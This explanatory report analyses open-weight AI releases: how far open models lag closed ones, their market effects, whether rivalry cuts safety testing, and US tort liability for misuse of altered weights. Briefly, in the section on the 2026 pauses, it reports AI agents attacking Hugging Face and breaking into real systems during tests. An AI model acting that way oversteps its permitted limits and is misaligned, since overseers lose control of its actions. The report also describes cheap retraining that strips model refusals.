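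K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' usual safeguards, so they compared only what the models could do. An ordinary customer might still get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses.

The agencies did not convert K3's results into a lag in months. The assessment shows that K3 was ahead of the best earlier open model and well behind the best closed models, but K3's overall hacking score is based on only one benchmark and is less certain than the others.

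### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because a model can be close on one skill and far behind on another. CAISI found that the same model lagged less in hacking than in overall ability, so there is no single lag to measure.

The measured lag also depends on how "catching up" is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculates its index from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this generous test, the average lag for early 2026 was four months. It rose to six when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

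Researchers also measure the lag from different starting dates. Suppose a closed developer releases model A on 1 January, another releases the stronger model B on 1 March, and an open model matches A on 1 May. AISI and yaroslavvb would count from the release of A and report a lag of four months. Epoch, by its own description of its method, would count from the last day A was still the best model, which gives two months. Under Epoch's method, the lag then grows until a better open model appears. If none had appeared by 1 July, the lag would be four months, and its average since 1 May would be three.

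The gap between open and closed models may be wider than public benchmarks show. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to tests they can see. Closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models to themselves, which public indexes cannot include. Benchmarks can also overstate how useful a model is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 sounds exaggerated, but a company choosing a coding model does care more about such tasks than about exam scores.

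Comparing models at equal token counts can overstate the gap for users with a fixed budget. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens for its simulated attacks, but a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker could therefore afford nearly twice as many runs with the open model. The gap is larger for people limited to home hardware. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier, longer than the large open models that few people can run at home.

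### What a lag does not measure

Every one of these figures compares open models with closed ones. None of them measures what a release did for another developer.

When a rival builds a successful closed model on released weights, open models can look further behind. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on open weights but sells access to it as a closed model. If Composer 2 had become the best coding model, it would have counted as progress at the closed frontier, and the measured lag of open models would have grown.

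The lag can also shrink without anyone learning from a release. An open developer might buy more chips or distil a closed model, or the leader might hold back its next model for testing. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and both may be closed. If an open release brings the runner-up from six months behind the leader to three, the leader's lead halves, but the lag between the leader and the best open model stays the same.

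### How to measure what a release contributed

Researchers could begin by identifying which models were built from released weights. Many developers name the model they started from. Where they don't, researchers can compare two published sets of weights, since a lightly fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original. This comparison doesn't work for closed products, whose weights outsiders cannot see. It also misses models that were trained only on another model's answers.

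To tell whether one model learned from another, some researchers look for shared verbal habits, such as words that both models use unusually often. On this evidence, DeepSeek seems to have switched from learning from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

A family tree shows who used a release but not how they would have done without it. To estimate that, researchers could compare companies that built on the weights with similar companies that did not:

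effect = (users' score after − before) − (non-users' score after − before)

Suppose the users' average score rises from 40 to 55 in six months, while the non-users' rises from 42 to 50. The users gained 15 points and the non-users 8, so the estimated effect is 7 points. Cursor increased its own training when it adopted K2.5, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the gains from both changes to the weights. For a reliable estimate, researchers would need to compare companies with similar staff, computing power and earlier progress, and there may be too few of them for a precise answer. Companies that didn't use the weights could still copy the published methods, so this design would miss that part of a release's effect.

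An experiment could isolate the effect of the weights. A laboratory would apply the same training recipe to the new release and to the best open model available before it, then record how much computing power each needed to reach a chosen score. If the new model needed 60 units and the old one 90, a company that can use 10 units a month would save about three months by starting from the new release.

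Running this experiment with a trillion-parameter model would be very expensive, but researchers could start with a smaller one. Cursor tested part of its recipe on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, training copies with three different amounts of computing power before giving each the same reinforcement learning. Several developers regularly publish models of about that size, so researchers could repeat the comparison after each release to see whether the savings are growing or shrinking.

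## Whether competition from open models leads developers to cut safety work

The race argument also depends on developers responding to a strong free model by taking less care. In the usual account, an open release takes customers from closed developers, who then launch their next models sooner and test them less. There is plenty of evidence about customer losses, but much less about changes in testing.

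### Do open models take customers?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months they had collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Their main usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. According to Uren (2026), 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens worldwide in the week ending 22 November.

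OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market. The committees warned that the data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run downloaded weights on their own machines. But the data also leave out people who pay for ChatGPT or buy directly from a closed laboratory, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The figures are better evidence of change over time than of open models' share of all AI use.

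*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) uses OpenRouter data to estimate the weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
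| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share hardly changed in the year after DeepSeek released R1, then fell sharply over six months. Moonshot posted K3's weights on 27 July 2026, too late to have caused the fall. The four companies' volume still grew almost fortyfold over the whole period. Some of the work that went to open models would otherwise have gone to these companies, and some would not have been done at all at closed-model prices.

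Token counts also exaggerate how much spending the closed developers have lost. In a study of mid-2025 data that Taboga cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices had still applied in July 2026, and all models from outside the four companies had cost the open-model price, the four companies would have received about 71% of spending with their 23% of tokens. At the same prices, the roughly 80% of tokens that closed models had in the 2025 study would have accounted for 97% of spending. The fall in their share of spending would therefore have been substantial, but much smaller than the fall in their share of tokens.

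The size of the price gap depends on the models. Uren reports the committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Fortune compared GPT-5.5, at $5.00 per million input tokens, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.14, which makes GPT-5.5 about 36 times as expensive. The models differ in quality, and neither comparison includes what it costs a company to run a model itself.

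Kimi K3 was much less of a bargain. Taboga compares the cost of running each model through the same large set of tests, which accounts for some models using more tokens to reach an answer.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
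| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used so many that the tests cost only 29% less to run, and it worked at half the speed. It put some pressure on the prices of the best closed models, but far less than R1 had eighteen months earlier.

The House investigation found that Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and that another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. These figures don't show how much the companies would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Anthropic. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility",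 so without open models it might have trained its own rather than bought access to a closed one. The startup Lindy is a clearer case of a lost customer. Taboga cites a report that Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Customers who adopt open models can also drop them later. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX, which bought it in August 2026, develops the closed Grok models.

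### Which companies felt the pressure

A company can lose market share without feeling much pressure if the market is growing fast enough. Share prices offer some evidence of how much investors expected the releases of R1 and K3 to hurt particular companies. Taboga compared closing prices at the start and end of a short window for each. The R1 window starts four days after the release because the market reacted late, and the K3 window starts the day before the announcement.

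| | R1 window, 24–27 January 2025 | K3 window, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks R1 worried investors because DeepSeek claimed to have trained it cheaply, which suggested that the industry might need fewer chips. K3 came with no such claim, and the companies that lost the most were Z.ai and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open models. Z.ai had made the strongest open-weight model before K3. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost little.

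These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not claim that the releases caused them. Both windows were during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices. Still, a 35% fall is hard to attribute to general market conditions when the S&P 500 lost 1.5%.

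If investors were right, other open developers had the most reason to hurry after K3. A hurried release from Z.ai might be more dangerous than one from OpenAI, because Z.ai can't withdraw the weights, though the usual argument concentrates on the leading closed developers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 fifty days after Moonshot announced K3. The House committees say that US government testers considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released up to then. No public evidence shows whether K3 led Z.ai to release it earlier.

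Taboga also explains that the leading closed companies might feel less pressure than their falling share suggests, because their customers pay for software tools, reliable service, security and someone to hold responsible, none of which comes with a file of weights. Moving an established system to another model also takes work. A closed company that loses its advantage in capability therefore has a reason to invest in the assurances that banks and hospitals want. This may improve data protection and reliability, but such customers are less likely to ask for research into rare catastrophes.

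### What the bond market can and cannot show

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for a reaction across many more releases. He collected 47 from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed, and followed the yields on US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Because many of these windows overlap, he estimated the effects of all the releases together. In simplified form, his model is:

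daily change in yield = usual trend + effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + error

Each effect depends on how many days the trading day falls before or after the release. Adding up the effects over the window gives the total movement associated with a typical release. The table shows the estimates for 30-year bonds in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

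| Type of release | Ordinary bonds | Inflation-protected bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Down 13–18 | Down 7–10 |
| Open | Up 11–15 | Up 7–9 |
| Difference | 27–30 | 15–18 |

The difference between open and closed releases is the most robust result. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 5,000 random sets of dates, changed the length of the window and left out individual releases, and the difference mostly held. The rise after open releases is less certain because it was hard to distinguish from the normal trend in some of these checks. He found no consistent difference based on how strong a model was, how far it trailed the frontier or whether an open model came from China.

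Higher long-term interest rates after open releases would be hard to interpret. In one economic theory, rates rise when people expect AI to make them very rich, because they have less need to save, but also when people expect AI to kill them, because they would not live to use their savings. Rates could also rise because companies borrow money to build products on open models. Developers might even choose release dates for reasons connected with the economy, in which case the releases may not have moved rates at all.

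The study also provides little evidence on whether closed developers lose money. Shares in large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates are imprecise, and over the full period the difference for the S&P 500 disappears. Björkegren left out Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, and his data end almost a year before K3. His results suggest that investors may distinguish between open and closed progress, but they don't show how either affects safety work.

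### Do closed developers launch sooner?

The most direct evidence is a post on X by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. About a week after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, he wrote that having a new competitor was "invigorating" and that "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would respond by launching some products earlier.

It is hard to identify a launch that Altman moved up in response to R1. OpenAI seems to have kept to its existing schedule when it released its reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1 came out. Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini was finished and would launch in about two weeks, and he had thanked outside safety researchers for testing it. Other products may have come out early, but the public record doesn't include the dates OpenAI had originally planned for them.

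Closed developers also launched new models soon after K3. Taboga notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days, overtaking K3 on a general index of model performance, and that Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic could not have trained a frontier model in a few days, so Opus 5 must have been close to ready. Some commentators think American laboratories hold finished models in reserve until a rival catches up, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. If they do, and the tests are already complete, an open release could change the launch date without changing the amount of testing.

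OpenAI also responded to open competition by publishing weights itself. At the end of January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness. When it announced gpt-oss that August, OpenAI said open models would complement its hosted ones and help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford or adapt closed models. Altman added that he wanted the world to build on American open models based on democratic values. These reasons suggest that OpenAI was responding to the spread of Chinese models, but none of them concerns lost sales.

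In July 2025 Altman postponed gpt-oss for the second time, even though Moonshot had released Kimi K2, a strong open rival, that same week. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because it could never take the weights back. OpenAI may also have wanted time to make the model more competitive.

### Do they test less?

An earlier launch affects safety only if developers cut testing or other precautions to achieve it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

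This report is the best public evidence that testing time has fallen, and it fits the race argument well. It came less than three months after R1, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A company might shorten its tests because a free model is taking its customers, or because it expects Google to launch next week. Automated tests can also cover more in a day than people could in a week, so days of testing are only a rough measure of care.

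None of this establishes that an open release caused any particular developer to drop a test. The argument could still be right, since companies have little reason to announce such decisions, but for now its supporters rely mainly on economic reasoning.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Leading developers' own policies allow them to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI published the April 2025 version, it said it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

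Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

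Both policies apply to any rival, open or closed, but an open release could trigger OpenAI's clause more easily. OpenAI can download an open model's weights and check how dangerous they are more thoroughly than it could with a closed model. An open model will also usually lack "comparable safeguards", because users can remove them. Bot Mutiny cites the House report's account of tests in which retraining Z.ai's newest model, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

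OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival is a weak limit if the rival's safeguards cost $4,400 to remove, because almost any precaution on a closed model is stronger. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is more demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. This condition is the marginal-risk test again, so many small increases in risk can still add up. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

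Anthropic's policy depends on its lead over the runner-up, which would normally be another closed company. As in the race model, an open release would shrink that lead only if it helped the runner-up or made another developer the runner-up.

Open models matter more if American companies agree to slow down together and worry only about China. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that such a slowdown "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, above all China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that anxiety about China leads people to seize on weak evidence that it is catching up, so no lead ever feels safe. If she is right, a widely publicised open release might make American companies less willing to slow down even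 when the measured gap hasn't changed.

The leading Chinese developers mostly publish their weights, but openness accounts for only part of this pressure. Moonshot would have been just as close to the frontier if it had kept K3's weights private. Publication adds pressure by letting other companies host and build on the model, and by making its abilities impossible to dismiss. A ban on publishing would remove that extra pressure but would not affect Moonshot's own progress.

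### The pauses of 2026

Both leading closed laboratories slowed down in the weeks after Moonshot announced K3, which suggests that competition from open models does not make caution impossible. On 18 August 2026, a month after the announcement, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It had already stopped work on its coming model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power.

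Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set in internal tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company took the August measures because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of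 an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. He seems to have treated rivals' progress as a reason to improve safety quickly, although such urgency could also be a reason to keep building.

These pauses count against the strongest form of the race argument. OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong, cheaper open rival, and they still gave up training time. But the pauses can't show how much that rival affected them, because security incidents came to light at the same time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day Moonshot announced K3. Anthropic then found its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Both companies faced public scrutiny and the risk of another attack, either of which would have been a reason to slow down.

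Suppose the attack alone would have led OpenAI to pause for four weeks, but fear of competitors cut this to two. An outsider would see OpenAI become more careful after K3, and would see the same thing if OpenAI had wanted a two-week pause regardless of competition.

The pauses also did fairly little harm to the developers' competitive position. The British and American estimates put the best open models roughly four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so a two-week pause used up about a tenth of that lead. OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. Neither decision shows what a company would do if a safety measure took six months and a rival was only four months behind, which is the situation that worried Bostrom.

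### The records that would settle it

Researchers could learn much more from a few dates that developers already have for every major model: when training finished, when internal and outside testers received the model, when the company planned to launch it and when it actually launched. They would also need a list of the planned tests and of any that the company shortened or dropped. Without these records, they could mistake time saved by faster software for carelessness, or a long delay caused by a chip shortage for caution.

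They could then compare testing before and after a rival's release. They could separate the effect of openness from that of a new competitor by using the gap between when a developer starts selling access to a model and when it posts the weights. If closed developers moved their launch dates when sales began, they were probably reacting to a strong new model. A further change after the weights were posted would be better evidence of a reaction to the weights themselves. K3's gap was only eleven days, and everyone knew the weights were coming. The longer gaps usual among American developers would be easier to study.

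Because dates alone would not show why a company changed its plans, researchers would also need the messages and meeting notes in which managers decided to launch, including any objections from safety staff. It would be strong evidence for the race argument if a manager wrote that the company could not wait three more weeks for a test because customers were moving to DeepSeek. Records of managers worrying only about Google would be evidence against blaming open models. Researchers should also examine launches that managers considered and rejected, since a study of completed launches alone would miss many of the cases in which managers heeded safety staff's objections.

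Companies are unlikely to publish such records voluntarily. Outside evaluators can sometimes see them, but the public may still learn little. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator could collect the same dates from every large developer and publish only averages, which would protect commercial secrets while showing whether testing time falls after open releases.

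## Who is legally responsible when a released model is altered and misused

Suppose company A publishes a model's weights. B, a hobbyist, retrains the model to stop refusing requests and uploads the altered copy to C's website. D downloads the copy and uses it to attack a hospital, which loses $10 million. D has committed a crime and owes the hospital compensation, but such attackers are hard to find and seldom have enough money to pay. The hospital will therefore look for someone else to sue, and A is probably the richest party in the chain.

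In the United States, the hospital would normally sue for negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Some courts may also treat models as products, in which case other rules would apply too.

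Judges have developed negligence law case by case, and it varies by state. They have little precedent for a case like the hospital's. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, lists a dozen tort suits over general-purpose models, all against Character.AI, OpenAI or xAI. They concern services the companies ran themselves, not weights somebody else downloaded and altered. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the best-known case, *Garcia*, and four related ones. Meta has defended its open-weight Llama models in court, but over copyright. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled largely in its favour in a suit by authors whose books it had used in training.

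### What the hospital has to prove

The hospital must show that each of the following is more likely than not.

| Element | What the hospital must prove | A's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | It suffered a kind of loss that negligence law covers | Lost income alone does not count |
| Duty | A had to take care to protect people like the hospital | Nobody has to prevent strangers' crimes |
| Breach | A reasonable developer would have acted differently | Other developers do the same |
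| But-for cause | Without A's carelessness, the loss would not have happened | D would have used another model |
| Proximate cause | The loss is closely enough connected to A's carelessness | B and D broke the connection |

The type of injury could also make a negligence claim harder. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone but allow claims for income lost because of physical damage. Suppose D's attack destroyed $4 million of equipment and the hospital lost $6 million in income while waiting for replacements. The hospital could claim the full $10 million. If D only locked the hospital's files, A could argue that the whole loss was economic and that negligence law doesn't cover it. Courts have made exceptions, notably in cases about stolen data. A patient whose condition worsened because the hospital had to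 cancel an operation would have a bodily injury, so A couldn't make this argument.

### Does A have to protect the hospital?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, says that people ordinarily have a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A's licence doesn't remove that duty, because the hospital never agreed to it. Choi notes that defendants rarely dispute that they owe a duty, but also that people usually have no duty to stop others from doing harm unless they have a special relationship with them or have made the danger worse.

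A would point to gun cases. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers, in marketing their guns, owed no duty of care to people later shot by criminals with illegally obtained guns. The makers did not control the shooters, and the guns had passed through several hands. A would argue that its position is similar, because its weights passed through B and C and it has never heard of D.

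The hospital could answer with a Florida case that Ramakrishnan cites. In 2008 the state's supreme court held that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. By analogy, a developer would have to protect dangerous weights from thieves, and it would be odd if the developer owed no care when giving the same weights to everyone. But publishing a model, unlike a theft of anthrax, helps researchers and businesses. A court could reasonably accept more risk for that reason, though it seems a poor reason to excuse A from taking care altogether.

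In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer published by the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) find that most American courts hold people liable for carelessly enabling others to do reasonably foreseeable harm. But they warn that states could split over AI, as they have over guns, so the same attack on hospitals in two states might lead to a jury trial in one and a dismissal in the other.

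A might also say that it gave the model away for the public good. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that this earns it no immunity. The paper traces the idea of special treatment for open releases to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits and that courts have largely abandoned. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, someone who carelessly gives away tainted food can be as liable as someone who sells it, though legislatures have since protected some donors. The comparison supports a duty to take care, but it helps less in deciding what care A should have taken, because the skills that make a model dangerous also make it useful, while a donor loses nothing of value by throwing out spoiled food.

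### Was it careless to publish?

Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In a simple version of a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, it is careless to skip a precaution when

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the loss.

Suppose A could have spent $2 million to give hospitals' software suppliers three months' access to the model before publishing it, to find and repair flaws. If this would have cut the chance of the $10 million loss from 50% to 20%, it would have reduced the expected loss by $3 million, more than the precaution cost, and A was careless to skip it. If the chance would have fallen only to 40%, the reduction would have been $1 million, and skipping the precaution was reasonable. A real court would have to count every likely victim, not just one hospital, and nobody could give it such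 precise probabilities.

Keeping the weights private would have prevented more harm but also sacrificed more. Ramakrishnan stresses that the losses include benefits to people who never pay the developer, such as outside safety researchers. A jury that ignored these benefits would find too many releases careless.

Courts would also consider the practices of other companies. The RAND primer predicts that they will treat a failure to follow common safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. But following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

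Developers of open models have no single custom for the court to follow. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make the model by retraining it, while Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability* that Kevin Frazier, a fellow lawyer, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because AI norms are still so new. Choi suggests borrowing a rule from medicine, under which a doctor who follows an established school of thought has taken enough care even if other doctors disagree. This rule would protect A if respected developers published comparable models in the same way. It would also let a careless industry set its own standard, which the tugboat decision was meant to prevent.

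A could argue that courts should judge how it published the model but not its choice to publish. Ramakrishnan thinks this would fail. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Few models are that harmful, but the case shows that courts are willing to consider whether a product should have been on the market.

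A's own tests could help either side. They show that A took care over safety, but if they revealed that the model had hacking skills and A released it anyway, the hospital could use them to show that A knew of the danger. The hospital might then seek punitive damages, which courts can award for reckless conduct on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan therefore worries that tort law gives developers a reason not to look for risks.

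### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The hospital has to show that A's carelessness caused the loss, which is harder than showing that D used A's model. If the hospital argues that A should have trained the model to refuse more firmly, A can answer that B would have easily removed those refusals too. The hospital would have a stronger case if it objected to something B couldn't undo, such as A's decision to publish the weights before software suppliers had time to prepare.

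A would then argue that D could have done the same damage with another open model, published by company E. Whether this defense works depends on what D did with the models. Under the ordinary but-for test in Section 26 of the Restatement, conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Section 27 adds a rule for several acts that occur at the same time, each of which would have been enough to cause the harm alone. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Neither fire passes the but-for test, since the other would have destroyed the house anyway. The law still treats both as causes, because otherwise two careless people could each escape liability by blaming the other.

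| What D did | Would the loss have happened without A's release? | Did A's release cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Used A's model and had no workable alternative | No | Yes, under section 26 |
| Used A's model to break in and E's to do the damage, and needed both | No | Yes, under section 26 |
| Ran both at once, and either would have done all the damage that night | Yes | Yes, under section 27 |
| Used only A's model, but would otherwise have used E's | Yes | Disputed |
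| Used only E's model | Yes | No |

A's argument that D could have used a substitute concerns the fourth case. E's model was available but was never part of the attack, so the situation is more like a single fire in a dry forest where someone else might have dropped a match than two fires burning together. E is clearly not liable for a model that D left unused. If A also escapes liability because E's model existed, the hospital cannot recover from either developer, even though everyone knows D used A's model.

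Read literally, section 26 favours A, because the hospital would have lost the money anyway. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough to produce the harm. A's weights were part of such a set and E's were not, so A's release would count as a cause. A court that accepted this test could reject A's argument, or consider E's model only when deciding how much A should pay. Wright's test seems fairer to the victim, but the hospital can't count on a court adopting it.

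Under the ordinary test, A's argument still needs evidence. D might not have known about E's model, or might have failed with it. If D would have tried only once, then:

chance that the hospital would have escaped = 1 − (chance that D would have used E's model × chance that it would have worked)

Suppose there is an 80% chance D would have switched to E's model and a 50% chance the attack would then have worked. Without A's release, the hospital would have had a 60% chance of escaping harm, so it has shown that the release probably caused the harm. If the figures are 90% and 70%, the chance of escape is 37%, and the hospital fails to show this. If the attack would certainly have worked with E's model but done only $6 million of damage, A's release caused the other $4 million.

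Testers make much the same comparisons when they measure marginal risk. For instance, Kimi K3's lead over earlier open models in simulated attacks would help the case of a hospital whose attacker had used K3, if the attack needed that extra skill. But as more developers publish strong models, each can point to more substitutes, so A's defence gets stronger even if its model remains just as dangerous.

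### When nobody can tell whose model it was

The hospital may not know which model D used. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a victim of theft may never learn that AI was involved. If the weights were downloaded, the developer has no logs to check either. Ramakrishnan sees a perverse incentive, because the riskier way to release a model also makes it harder to prove that the model caused harm. He adds that negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a court can treat choosing a riskier release as careless in itself.

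Courts sometimes accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a ship's captain who did not turn back for a crew member missing for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but in 1962 a federal appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages. In a 1998 case, an appeals court held that a jury may infer causation if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened. These decisions could help the hospital show that a more careful release would have prevented the attack. They help less if the hospital can't show that the model was A's, because the shipowner's identity was never in doubt.

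If C still has the altered copy, an expert may be able to match its weights to the original. But D might have deleted everything, and the hospital could then show only that D had used one of four open models. Under section 28 of the Restatement, a court can then require each developer to prove that its model did not cause the harm. The rule comes from a 1948 case in which two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a third man in the eye. However, the hospital would have to sue all four developers and prove that each had been careless. One might be in China, where it would be hard to enforce an American judgment, and another might have tested its model thoroughly.

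Market-share liability is one way around this problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court heard a case about DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. Around 200 companies had made it, and after so many years the daughters usually couldn't tell which one had supplied their mothers. The court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay according to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the drug the daughter's mother took. The hospital's $10 million would be divided as follows.

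| Developer | Market share | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $4 million |
| E | 30% | $3 million |
| F | 20% | $2 million |
| G | 10% | $1 million |

In 1988 the same court confirmed that each company owes only its own share. If F is beyond the reach of American courts, the hospital recovers $8 million and bears the remaining $2 million. If A proves that it published its weights after the attack, it pays nothing, and the court has to decide whether the others should pay more.

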